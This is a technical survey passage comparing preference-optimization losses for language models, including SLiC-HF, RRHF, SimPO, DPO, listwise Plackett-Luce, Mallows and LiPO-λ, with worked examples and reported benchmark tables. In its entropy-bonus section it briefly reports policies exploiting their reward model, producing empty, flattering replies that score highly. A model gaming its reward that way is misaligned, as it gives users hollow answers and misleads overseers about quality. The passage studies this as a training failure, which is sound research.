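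In the running example, an annotator chooses A, with 40 tokens and a log-probability of −60, over B, with 25 tokens and −45. SLiC-HF's hinge term is 1 + 60 − 45 = 16. A's average log-probability per token is −1.5, which exceeds B's −1.8, so RRHF's ranking term is zero and only its supervised term raises A's probability. DPO penalizes the pair because A's log-ratio is lower than B's.

Any of the three scores can go into any of the losses:

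| Score | A's lead over B | Hinge, no margin | Hinge, margin 1 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | −15 | 15 | 16 | 15.0 |
| Average per token | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Log-ratio × 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.04 |

The rows are in different units, so the sizes of the losses can't be compared between them, but the sign of the lead can. Changing the score changes whether the policy ranks the pair correctly. Switching from hinge to logistic loss does not change the ranking and mostly affects how strongly training pushes on a pair that is already, or nearly, in the right order. Tang and colleagues found little difference between the two losses when both were applied to log-ratios.

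The scores also lead to different final policies. SLiC-HF's hinge term reaches zero when A is about 2.7 times as likely as B, even though A is 15 tokens longer. The reference model gives A a log-probability 9 nats below B's. At DPO's optimum, with quality as the reward, A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 3 nats. This would narrow the gap to 6 nats, so the policy would still be about 400 times as likely to write B as A.

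Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, make this relation explicit by rewriting the DPO margin as

β[log π(y_chosen|x) − log π(y_rejected|x)] − β[log π_ref(y_chosen|x) − log π_ref(y_rejected|x)]

In this form DPO is a loss on raw log-probabilities, like SLiC-HF, but each pair has its own required lead. For A and B that lead is 0.1 × (−9) = −0.9. Because the lead is computed from the reference model, it accounts for A's greater length and everything else that made A improbable to begin with.

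### The original experiments

Both methods were meant as simpler substitutes for PPO, which usually keeps four models in memory. Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summaries of Reddit posts, with 117,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries written by other models. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, ordered eight sampled summaries per post and served as the automatic evaluator. The table shows how often the ranking model rated each system's summaries above the human-written ones.

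| Training | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Further fine-tuning on human-preferred summaries | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF on the human comparisons | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF on ranked samples | 86.2% | 38.0 |

Using the same ranking model for training and judging favours SLiC-HF on ranked samples, but human raters also preferred its summaries. Shown four summaries for each of 100 posts, they chose SLiC-HF's as best 73% of the time and the human-written one 13%. They also preferred SLiC-HF to an earlier 6-billion-parameter PPO model, by 66% to 34%. However, SLiC-HF's summaries were somewhat longer, and at equal length the two systems performed about equally well.

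Length was a larger problem when SLiC-HF trained directly on the human comparisons. The hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer, so the researchers had to use the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint. They suspected that training on text from other models caused the growth. The raw score may have contributed, because a long winner starts with a large deficit that training can close only by making long text more probable.

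Yuan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. Each prompt had four responses sampled from the model and two from the dataset, all scored by a reward model. Starting from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA with an average reward of −1.18, RRHF reached −1.03 over three runs and −0.96 with a different sampling method. PPO also reached −1.03, using hyperparameters taken from another model's configuration. Human judges gave RRHF 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses against PPO, which is effectively a draw, although the paper describes it as a win for RRHF.

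In an ablation, training with the full loss gave an average reward of −1.03, while training with the supervised term alone gave −1.14, so the ranking term accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement over Alpaca. The trained model's average reward was close to that of the best response in each training list. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model trained with RRHF learns to produce in one attempt a response that would otherwise require drawing several samples and selecting the best with a reward model.

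### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, combined RRHF's length-normalized score with a margin γ and the logistic loss:

−log σ((β/|y_chosen|) log π(y_chosen|x) − (β/|y_rejected|) log π(y_rejected|x) − γ)

The loss uses no reference model or supervised term. With β = 2 and γ = 1, both within the recommended ranges, A's scaled lead over B is 0.6. This is 0.4 short of the margin, so the loss is 0.91 and training continues to widen the gap, even though RRHF's ranking term is zero for this pair. γ only shifts the point at which the gradient begins to fade, and does not cap the gap as IPO's target does.

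Meng and colleagues justify the score by arguing that decoding favours responses with a high average log-probability, so training should rank responses by the same quantity. DPO doesn't rank them this way, and after DPO training the chosen response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs. The argument fits beam search better than ordinary sampling. Beam search often compares finished texts by their length-normalized log-probability, while sampling draws one token at a time and never compares whole responses. A more practical reason for using the score is that removing the length normalization made SimPO's responses longer and worse.

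They used each method to train two versions of Mistral-7B on prompts from UltraFeedback. The Base version had only supervised fine-tuning on public data, while the Instruct version was an off-the-shelf chat model that generated the responses for its own training pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. These rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. CPO is SLiC-HF with a logistic loss instead of the hinge.

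| Method | Score | Loss | Supervised term | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| SLiC-HF | raw | hinge | yes | 10.9% | 24.1% |
| CPO | raw | logistic | yes | 9.8% | 23.8% |
| RRHF | per token | hinge | yes | 11.6% | 25.3% |
| DPO | log-ratio | logistic | no | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | per token | logistic | no | 21.5% | 32.1% |

SLiC-HF and CPO differ by about a point or less, which is consistent with the view that the choice between hinge and logistic loss matters little. RRHF and SimPO use the same length-normalized score, up to a constant, but differ by 10 points in the Base setting and 7 in the Instruct setting, so length normalization alone cannot explain SimPO's lead. The margin and the absence of a supervised term are the other possible explanations, and the table cannot separate their effects. The ranking of methods also depends on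 the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions scored without a correction for length, CPO beat SimPO in the Instruct setting by 22.6% to 21.0%.

Liao and colleagues argue that a constant margin is a poor replacement for the reference model. A stock reply such as "That's a great question" is fairly likely after any prompt, so a score based only on the policy's probability overrates it. Taking the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's roughly cancels this effect, as long as the two models stay close. Their method, RMiPO, measures how much the prompt raises each response's probability and requires a smaller margin when the chosen response is already well ahead on this measure. They report better results than SimPO.

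They are also wrong to claim that γ determines the optimum while β only changes the steepness of the curve. If a share p of annotators prefer one response, the optimal gap in average log-probability is (log(p/(1 − p)) + γ)/β, which depends on both.

### Deriving SimPO from an entropy bonus

DPO follows from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whereas SimPO began as a design without such a derivation. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply one by replacing the penalty with a bonus for entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses:

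maximize over π: average of r(x, y) under π, plus α × entropy of π

The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(x, y)/α), so the reward is α log π(y|x) + α log Z(x). As in DPO, subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels the last term. This leaves the logistic loss on raw log-probabilities, which is in effect DPO with a reference model that assigns every text the same probability.

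Çağatan and Akgün state that SimPO's margin and length normalization do not follow from this derivation and are practical additions. The normalization conflicts with the derivation, because dividing α by the response's length turns the last term into (α/|y|) log Z(x), which cancels only when both responses are equally long. The objective also has an unattractive optimum, since where rewards are equal it spreads probability evenly over all texts, nearly all of which are gibberish.

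If the entropy bonus explained SimPO's performance, it should also work in online reinforcement learning, where the policy writes new responses during training and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on the Reddit summarization task with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every model soon began to exploit the reward model, whatever the size of the bonus, although training with a KL penalty is known to work well at that rate. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model improved on its starting point, but it did equally well without the bonus. The largest model was also stable at 10⁻⁷, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at half that rate. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that failed and fall in the stable ones, the opposite of what we would expect if higher entropy prevented exploitation. Each configuration ran only once, so the middle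 model's failure may be due to chance.

Yuan and colleagues had seen a similar failure in RRHF. When they sampled responses from the policy during training, the average reward jumped to 0.34, but the model produced friendly, empty replies that thanked the user and offered more help. Adding a KL penalty lowered the reward to −0.86, still better than PPO, and restored sensible text. Offline SimPO avoids this kind of failure at least partly because its training pairs are fixed, so the policy cannot gain by generating new text that a reward model wrongly scores highly. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and the margin partly substitute for a reference model. Neither comes from the entropy bonus, so the derivation doesn't explain why SimPO works.

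### When the score is also a probability

Only the order of a search engine's scores matters, so RankSVM can leave their overall level unconstrained. SLiC-HF's hinge term and the DPO and IPO losses also leave the level unconstrained, but in a language model the level determines how often the policy generates the responses. RRHF's ranking term likewise doesn't change when all the average per-token log-probabilities fall by the same amount.

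The supervised term makes up for this by fixing the level of at least one score. How much it matters varies between experiments. When Liu and colleagues trained BRIO on the ranking loss alone, the model could still pick good summaries from BART's candidates, with a ROUGE-1 of 47.3, but it could no longer write summaries itself. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, however, found that SLiC kept about 85% of its gain without any regularization. The best weight for the ranking loss also varies. BRIO did best with a weight of 100, whereas RRHF got worse at 10 or 100. These experiments used different models, tasks and margins, so we can't tell from them what makes a ranking loss safe to use alone.

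Nothing in SimPO's loss fixes the level. Meng and colleagues nevertheless measured a low KL divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the general robustness of language models. None of these factors is part of the loss, so someone who changes the learning rate or the data cannot rely on the loss to limit the drift.

A policy can also earn a high reward without ordering responses well. In the RRHF experiments, the models trained with PPO and RRHF both averaged a reward of −1.03, but the PPO model gave the better of two existing responses a higher average log-probability in only 46% of test pairs, compared with 62% for the RRHF model.

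## Full rankings: from the Plackett-Luce model to PRO and listwise DPO

BRIO and RRHF train on lists of responses, but their losses add up penalties over pairs. The Plackett-Luce model assigns a probability to the whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on down the list. Luce's choice rule of 1959 gives the probability of each choice, and R. L. Plackett applied it to complete rankings in 1975.

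### Repeated choice of the best remaining response

With the reward r as the log-strength, Luce's rule gives the ranking y₁, y₂, …, y_K the probability

product over i of exp(r(x, yᵢ)) / [exp(r(x, yᵢ)) + exp(r(x, yᵢ₊₁)) + … + exp(r(x, y_K))]

The last factor is always 1, because only one response remains. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Adding independent Gumbel noise to every reward and sorting the responses by the noisy rewards produces the same ranking probabilities.

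Fen Xia and colleagues brought the model to search ranking in 2008 under the name ListMLE, which trains a scoring function to maximize the likelihood of the correct document order for each query. (Liu and colleagues later compared it directly with pairwise losses on language models.)

Listwise DPO replaces each reward with β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), as in the pairwise derivation. The factor exp(β log Z(x)) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator at every stage, so it cancels. The loss is the negative logarithm of the product above, with the implicit reward s in place of r.

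In the running example, the scores of A, B, C and D are −0.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.6, and their exponentials are 0.819, 1.492, 1 and 0.549. Suppose the annotator's ranking is A, B, C, D.

| Stage | Responses left | Picked | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 0.819 / 3.859 = 0.212 |
| 2 | B, C, D | B | 1.492 / 3.041 = 0.491 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 1 / 1.549 = 0.646 |

The product is 0.067 and the loss is 2.70. At the start of training, all 24 orders were equally likely and the loss was 3.18.

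The alternative is to split the ranking into its six pairs. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, note that OpenAI did this with the rankings it collected for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Multiplying the six pair probabilities in the example gives 0.027, well below 0.067, because the product treats the pairs as independent, even though in a ranking A must beat C if A beats B and B beats C. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* argues that pairwise training is therefore statistically less efficient.

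### PRO

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRO, which uses the same stages with a different score. Like RRHF, it scores a response by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model. It also adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the top response, with a weight that grows with the length of the list. In the running example, the per-token averages already follow the annotator's order, except for a tie between B and C. The ranking part of the loss is still 2.84, higher than listwise DPO's, because the scores are so close together.

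PRO also adds a temperature to restore the reward gaps that a plain ranking discards. At each stage, it multiplies a rejected response's score by the gap between its reward and the chosen response's, and multiplies the chosen response's score by the largest such gap. Song and colleagues intend this to penalize a bad response more heavily than a near-miss. The effect can be small because the scores are negative, so a near-miss's smaller multiplier leaves its score closer to zero and increases its share of the denominator. In the first stage of the example, with quality as the reward, the temperature raises the downward push on D only from 0.89 to 0.98 times the push on B.

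Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, adding a third response from Alpaca or ChatGPT to each pair. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with a reward model not used in training.

| Training | Original pairs | With an Alpaca response | With a ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best response | 48.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| RRHF | 52.3 | 55.4 | 63.1 |
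| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |

PRO's lead over DPO on the original pairs cannot come from ranking longer lists, since each prompt has only two responses. Fine-tuning on the best response alone gained 15 points when ChatGPT's responses were added, so most of the improvement from left to right comes from better training text.

An ablation tested the ranking more directly by keeping only the first stage, the choice of the best response, which lowered the score from 58.7 to 58.1 with Alpaca's responses and from 68.0 to 67.8 with ChatGPT's. Removing the temperature alone changed the score by less than half a point, and removing the supervised term alone mostly lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference text. But removing both lowered the score to 32.3 on the Alpaca lists, below untrained LLaMA's 38.9. BRIO had a similar problem when trained on its ranking loss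 alone.

### Near-copies and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under Luce's rule, the odds between two responses don't depend on the rest of the list. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. *RLHF and IIA* illustrates the problem with it using guesses at someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" have equal scores, each has a one-in-two chance of being chosen. Adding "feline" with the same score reduces the chance of "dog" to one in three, although just as many people prefer dogs as before.

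The same thing happens in the running example if we add a near-copy of B with the same score. The sum of exponentials rises from 3.86 to 5.35, so A's chance of coming first drops from 0.212 to 0.153, though no rater has changed their mind. The error comes from assuming independent noise. An annotator who likes B more than average will also like its copy more than average, so the copy should take first places from B and hardly any from A.

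This assumption fails more often for language-model responses than in the Plackett-Luce model's original uses, because responses sampled from one model for one prompt often differ only in wording, while horses in a race and candidates in an election are mostly distinct.

When training infers scores from choices, the error favours A. Suppose annotators still put A first 21.2% of the time and divide B's 38.7% evenly between B and its copy. A's fitted score is then 0.09 above B's, whereas without the copy it was 0.6 below. This even split between B and a single copy always shifts the difference by log 2, or 0.69, which at β = 0.1 is 6.9 nats of log-ratio.

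*RLHF and IIA* proves that this can reverse the outcome of training. In its simulations, 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another, everyone is indifferent between responses of the same kind, and the initial model writes the popular kind 80% of the time. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model learn to produce the popular kind when trained on choices between two responses, but almost only the unpopular kind when trained on choices from larger sets. Training favors the unpopular kind whenever the popular kind's support is smaller than its average share of the sets that contain both kinds. For sets of four from this initial model, that share is 66%. This is perverse because a model that already writes mostly popular responses needs a larger majority to keep doing so.

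One experiment with real text used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave fuller ones. A simulated annotator chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, regardless of how many GPT-4 answers there were. A reward model trained on one answer of each type agreed with the annotator on about 70% of test pairs. When each training set contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, agreement fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The experiment used one prompt and a deliberately lopsided design, so it shows that a realistic reward model can fail this way, but not how often.

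These results concern choices of a single best response, and full rankings behave differently. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer two near-copies to a third, distinct response. If annotators name only their favourite, the copies receive 30% each and the third response 40%, so the fit ranks the third response first. If annotators rank all three and order the copies at random, the best Plackett-Luce fit gives each copy twice the strength of the third response. This order is correct, but the gap is too wide, because 60% support corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. The copies would rank first even with 45% support, because each annotator who prefers them places two responses above the third, and the likelihood counts both as evidence. Listwise DPO on full rankings therefore tends to overrate responses that the sampler repeats, whereas training on only the best response underrates them.

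Splitting the lists into pairs, which *RLHF and IIA* suggests as a heuristic, recovers the ratio of 1.5 exactly in this example. SLiC can still fail on pairs because it scores responses by raw log-probability, and an idea's probability is spread over all its phrasings. If 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 phrasings to one with 100, a model that matches the 60-40 split between individual phrasings gives the preferred idea only 13% of the total probability. *RLHF and IIA* predicts that this will favour long responses, which can be worded in more ways. DPO on pairs avoids the problem because it divides by the reference model's probability, which is spread over the same phrasings.

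*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes replacing the reward with a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats by majority vote. In its simulation, standard training chose the majority's favourite of two options but switched to the other when the data included a third. The lottery kept nearly all its probability on the majority's favourite in both cases. The paper describes standard training as violating independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), whereas *RLHF and IIA* criticizes standard training for assuming IIA. Both are right, because the odds between two options don't depend on the other options when the scores are fixed, but the scores themselves depend on which options the annotators saw.

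### Ties, gaps and unreliable lower ranks

The Plackett-Luce probabilities of all strict orders add up to one, so the model gives ties zero probability. If two responses are equally good, one must still come first in the data, and the loss treats that order as a real preference. Extended versions of the model allow ties, but listwise DPO and PRO use the strict form.

Responses can also be impossible to order. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) give the example of two captions for an empty table, one placing a bowl of fruit on it and the other a pitcher of water. To avoid such cases, they had a language model add errors to an accurate video caption one at a time. Each caption in the resulting chain contains all the errors of the previous caption plus a new one, so the order is unambiguous.

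They then trained two vision-language models on these chains. On ten-point scales, listwise DPO scored between 0 and 0.13 points higher than a method that used the same captions but treated all except the best as equally bad. The order within the list therefore added little, even when it was noise-free. Ordinary DPO on the top two captions scored slightly lower still in most comparisons, but it was also trained on less text.

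A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the responses are, as with the two lists from Liu and colleagues. The lower ranks are often the least reliable, since annotators and reward models can usually pick out a good response more easily than they can sort several mediocre ones. Each stage still contributes a full log-likelihood term.

Tang and Feng varied how much of a five-response ranking they used. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 39.2% for the best response alone, 42.0% for the top two, 41.1% for the top three and 39.9% for the full order. On Arena-Hard the top three did best, though by less than the margin of error. These runs used a different ranking model, described below. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* found instead that longer rankings kept improving listwise DPO. But it measured how well the trained model ordered existing responses, and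 its training data excluded lists in which neighbouring responses had similar rewards. Longer rankings may well help once such filtering has removed most of the noise.

### Allowing for a wrong ranking

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the Plackett-Luce model but assume that some of the rankings are wrong. An imagined adversary may move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other, and the policy trains against the worst case:

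(1 − ρ) × loss on the observed ranking + ρ × loss on the worst ranking

Ten responses have 3.6 million possible orders, so checking every one would be slow. Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking is the reverse of the policy's own order, so a single sort finds it. In the running example, that ranking is D, A, C, B, with a loss of 4.26. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 2.78.

The second term pulls the scores back together, which keeps them from growing without limit. For a single pair, the robust loss has its minimum at a margin of 2.94, the same as DPO with a label of 0.95 instead of 1. Some of the benefit may therefore come from label smoothing.

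In offline tests on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues corrupted the training rankings and measured Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, against clean rankings.

| Training rankings | DPO | Listwise DPO | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
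| A lower response moved to the top of every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The correction slightly reduces performance on clean data and helps most when the top of the list is wrong, but with ρ = 0.10 it did worse than no correction. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, ordinary DPO scored higher than listwise DPO on clean rankings (0.298 versus 0.288).

The evidence for longer lists was weaker in online training, where a reward model ranked the policy's own responses. Without the robust correction, going from two responses to four lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses from 25.0% to 23.8%. With the correction at ρ = 0.05, the win rate was 27.7% with two responses and 28.9% with four. Most of the gain from 25.0% to 28.9% came from the correction.

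### Ranking by position alone

Tang and Feng replace the Plackett-Luce model itself. Their framework, RCPO, accepts any choice model that depends on the responses only through their rewards, and their main alternative belongs to the family that Colin Mallows introduced in 1957. A Mallows model has one central ranking, and other rankings become exponentially less likely with distance from it. In the variant that Tang and Feng use, the chance of choosing response y from a list of K is

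φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(K−1))

where d is the number of listed responses that the central ranking places above y, and φ, between 0 and 1, measures disagreement. With two responses, the better one wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), however large the difference in quality.

This model violates IIA but does not solve the problem of near-copies. If φ = 0.5 and the central ranking follows the policy's current order B, C, A, D, the chance of choosing A is 0.133. Adding a copy of B reduces it to 0.065, a steeper drop than under Plackett-Luce.

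For training, Tang and Feng replace the count d with a smooth version, the sum of σ(s(x, yᵢ) − s(x, y)) over the other responses yᵢ. For A, the true count is 2 and the smooth count is 1.60. They multiply this sum by −log φ, with φ estimated from the language model's entropy for each prompt, so prompts with less expected disagreement get more weight. The smoothing makes the loss depend on the size of the scores, whereas the Mallows model uses only their order. DPO gives the most weight to badly misordered pairs, with a weight of 0.99 at a margin of −5. The smoothed Mallows loss gives the most weight to pairs with equal scores and a weight of only 0.007 at a margin of −5, so a badly misordered pair, which may be mislabelled, has almost no influence.

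Tang and Feng fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses ranked by a reward model. The first two columns of win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for length.

| Model | Feedback | Corrected | Uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (DPO) | one pair | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| Bradley-Terry (DPO) | all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
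| Plackett-Luce | best response | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| Plackett-Luce | top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows | one pair | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows | top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

The Mallows model trained on the top two responses beats DPO by 13 points without the length correction but by less than one point with it, and SimPO's corrected rate of 44.2% is higher than both. Longer answers probably account for much of the improvement. The Mallows loss also produces most of the uncorrected gain when trained on pairs alone, so the shape of the loss matters at least as much as the richer feedback. In tests of other models, the Mallows loss had a lower length-corrected rate than DPO on Gemma-2-9B (55.6% vs. 58.0%) but a higher one on Mistral-7B (29.6% vs. 23.3%).

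The table's clearest support for the Plackett-Luce likelihood is the comparison between its top-two version and DPO on all the implied pairs. Both use the same information, but the top-two version scores 7 points higher with the length correction. The result is also a reason for caution about splitting lists into pairs to deal with near-copies, although the experiment did not test for them.

### Rankings as two distributions

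*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* presents f-RPO, which uses each ranked list to define two distributions, one of responses as winners and one of responses as losers, instead of modeling the probability of the ranking. Training estimates an f-divergence between them, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are, using the implicit reward to distinguish winners from losers. Higher-ranked responses appear more often as winners, and pairs further apart in rank get more weight.

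For four responses and the total-variation divergence, these weights reduce the loss to half of

−0.50 σ(s₁) − 0.25 σ(s₂) + 0.11 σ(s₃) + 0.64 σ(s₄)

where s₁ is the score of the top-ranked response. Training raises the first two responses and lowers the others, whatever their current order. Since every term contains just one score, β log Z(x) no longer cancels, so f-RPO gives up a property that all versions of DPO share. The paper proves that the implicit reward preserves the true order at the optimum, under conditions that these weights satisfy.

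In experiments with five-way rankings, a language-model judge compared each trained model with the base model it started from, which had no instruction tuning. The total-variation version won 81% of comparisons for Qwen 1.5B, 95% for Llama 3B and 55% for Llama 8B. Listwise DPO won 57%, 69% and 49%, and the Mallows loss fell in between. Base models are weak baselines because they often fail to follow instructions, so listwise DPO's 49% on Llama 8B is especially poor.

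The paper also reports training three models with ordinary and listwise DPO for the same number of steps. Listwise DPO improved the Spearman rank correlation with the target order by 0.005 to 0.014, and f-RPO added a further 0.03 to 0.11. Using the same number of steps favours the listwise methods because each of their examples contains five responses instead of two.

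## Search-engine metrics: from LambdaRank to LiPO-λ

Search researchers judge a ranking with a measure that, unlike the Plackett-Luce likelihood, reflects the gaps in quality between items and gives less weight to lower positions. Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen introduced discounted cumulative gain (DCG) in the early 2000s for lists of results that a user reads from the top down. Its usual form is

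DCG = sum over documents i of (2^ψᵢ − 1) / log(1 + τᵢ)

where ψᵢ is the document's relevance label and τᵢ its position. The numerator is the gain, and the logarithm is the discount. Many users stop before the bottom of the page, so a good document is worth less there. In second place it counts for 63% of what it would in first, and in tenth place for 29%. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives normalized DCG, or NDCG.

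Counting misordered pairs can rank two lists in the opposite order from DCG. *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) gives the example of a query with two relevant documents, which are at positions 1 and 50 in one list and at positions 3 and 40 in another. The second list is better by pair count, with 40 misordered pairs to the first list's 48. But the first list has the higher DCG, 1.70 compared with 0.99, using natural logarithms and a label of 1 for each relevant document.

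### LambdaRank

NDCG is hard to optimize directly because, as a function of the scores, it is flat or discontinuous everywhere (*Model Adaptation via Model Interpolation and Boosting for Web Search Ranking*, 2019). In the running example, the policy's scores rank the four responses B, C, A, D. With quality as the label, this order has a DCG of 1.79 out of a possible 2.06. Raising A's score from −0.2 to −0.01 leaves A in third place, so the DCG doesn't change. Once A's score passes C's, the DCG jumps by 0.085.

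In 2006, Christopher Burges and colleagues introduced LambdaRank, a way to train ranking models for NDCG even though the metric has no useful gradient. Their earlier method, RankNet, applied the logistic loss log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)) to pairs of documents, which is the DPO loss with a different score. Since an optimizer only needs gradients, they kept RankNet's gradient for each pair and multiplied it by the change in NDCG from swapping the two documents.

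LambdaRank began as a rule for computing gradients, without an explicit loss. In 2018, Xuanhui Wang and colleagues provided a theory for it, LambdaLoss, in which training alternates between ranking documents by their current scores and adjusting the scores while holding that ranking fixed. According to *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (2020), this theory lets researchers prove that a loss optimizes a lower bound on a ranking metric.

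### The weights in LiPO-λ

Liu and colleagues apply this method to language models by using the implicit reward as the score. Their LiPO-λ loss is

sum over pairs with ψᵢ > ψⱼ of Δᵢⱼ × log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| × |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|

where G is the gain. The weight Δᵢⱼ is the change in DCG from swapping the two responses. If every weight were 1, the loss would be DPO on all pairs. The positions come from the policy's current scores, so the weights change during training, whereas ListMLE uses the fixed order of the labels.

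In the example, A's gain is 0.866 and B's is 0.516, a gap of 0.350. A ranks third and B first, so their discount factors are 0.721 and 1.443, which differ by 0.721. The weight is 0.350 × 0.721 = 0.253. Multiplying it by DPO's weight for the pair, σ(−m) = 0.646, gives a gradient coefficient of 0.163.

| Pair | Gain gap | Discount gap | Weight | DPO coefficient | LiPO-λ coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
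| A over B | 0.350 | 0.721 | 0.253 | 0.646 | 0.163 |
| A over C | 0.452 | 0.189 | 0.085 | 0.550 | 0.047 |
| A over D | 0.794 | 0.100 | 0.079 | 0.401 | 0.032 |
| B over C | 0.102 | 0.532 | 0.054 | 0.401 | 0.022 |
| B over D | 0.444 | 0.821 | 0.365 | 0.269 | 0.098 |
| C over D | 0.342 | 0.289 | 0.099 | 0.354 | 0.035 |

B and D have the largest weight because they differ clearly in quality and occupy the first and last positions. Their coefficient is smaller than that of A and B because the policy already orders them correctly. A and D have the largest quality gap, but they are adjacent at the bottom of the list, so their weight is less than a third of the weight for A and B.

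The weights determine how much each pair counts in the loss, but they don't set a target margin for it. Each pair enters the sum only in its preferred order, so increasing its margin always lowers the loss, as in DPO with a single label.

The exponential in the gain also has much less effect in LiPO than in search. The three public search datasets described in *Learning to Rank when Grades Matter* (2023) have relevance grades from 0 to 4, so a grade of 4 has fifteen times the gain of a grade of 1. LiPO's labels lie between 0 and 1, where the gain 2^ψ − 1 is always within 0.09 of the label ψ.

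### Seven losses on the same lists

Liu and colleagues compared seven losses on Reddit TL;DR, the summarization task also used for SLiC-HF, and on the helpful part of AnthropicHH, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The policy, a 770-million-parameter T5-large, generated eight responses per prompt after supervised fine-tuning. An 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL ranking model then compared the responses in pairs. On held-out human comparisons, its choices matched people's 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue. All the losses used log-ratio scores with β = 0.05, and the pairwise losses used every pair.

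The table gives win rates against the supervised fine-tuning targets. The ranking model judged one set of comparisons, and PaLM 2-L-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, judged the other. PaLM 2-L-IT scored each comparison eight times, and four of those times the order of the responses was reversed.

| Loss | TL;DR, ranking model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | AnthropicHH, ranking model | AnthropicHH, PaLM 2 |
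|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Pointwise logistic | 64.1% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 25.7% |
| Softmax | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| ListMLE (listwise DPO) | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The pointwise losses did badly even though they use the label values. Liu and colleagues conclude that training needs comparisons, but a more specific problem with the squared error is that its targets are too high. The labels average about 0.5, so at β = 0.05 the average target is a log-ratio of about 10 nats. The log-ratio averaged over the reference model's own responses equals minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. The training responses came from roughly that distribution, so a policy could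 reach the targets only by memorizing those responses. The pointwise logistic loss has its optimum at log(ψ/(1 − ψ)), which averages close to zero, and this may be why it did better.

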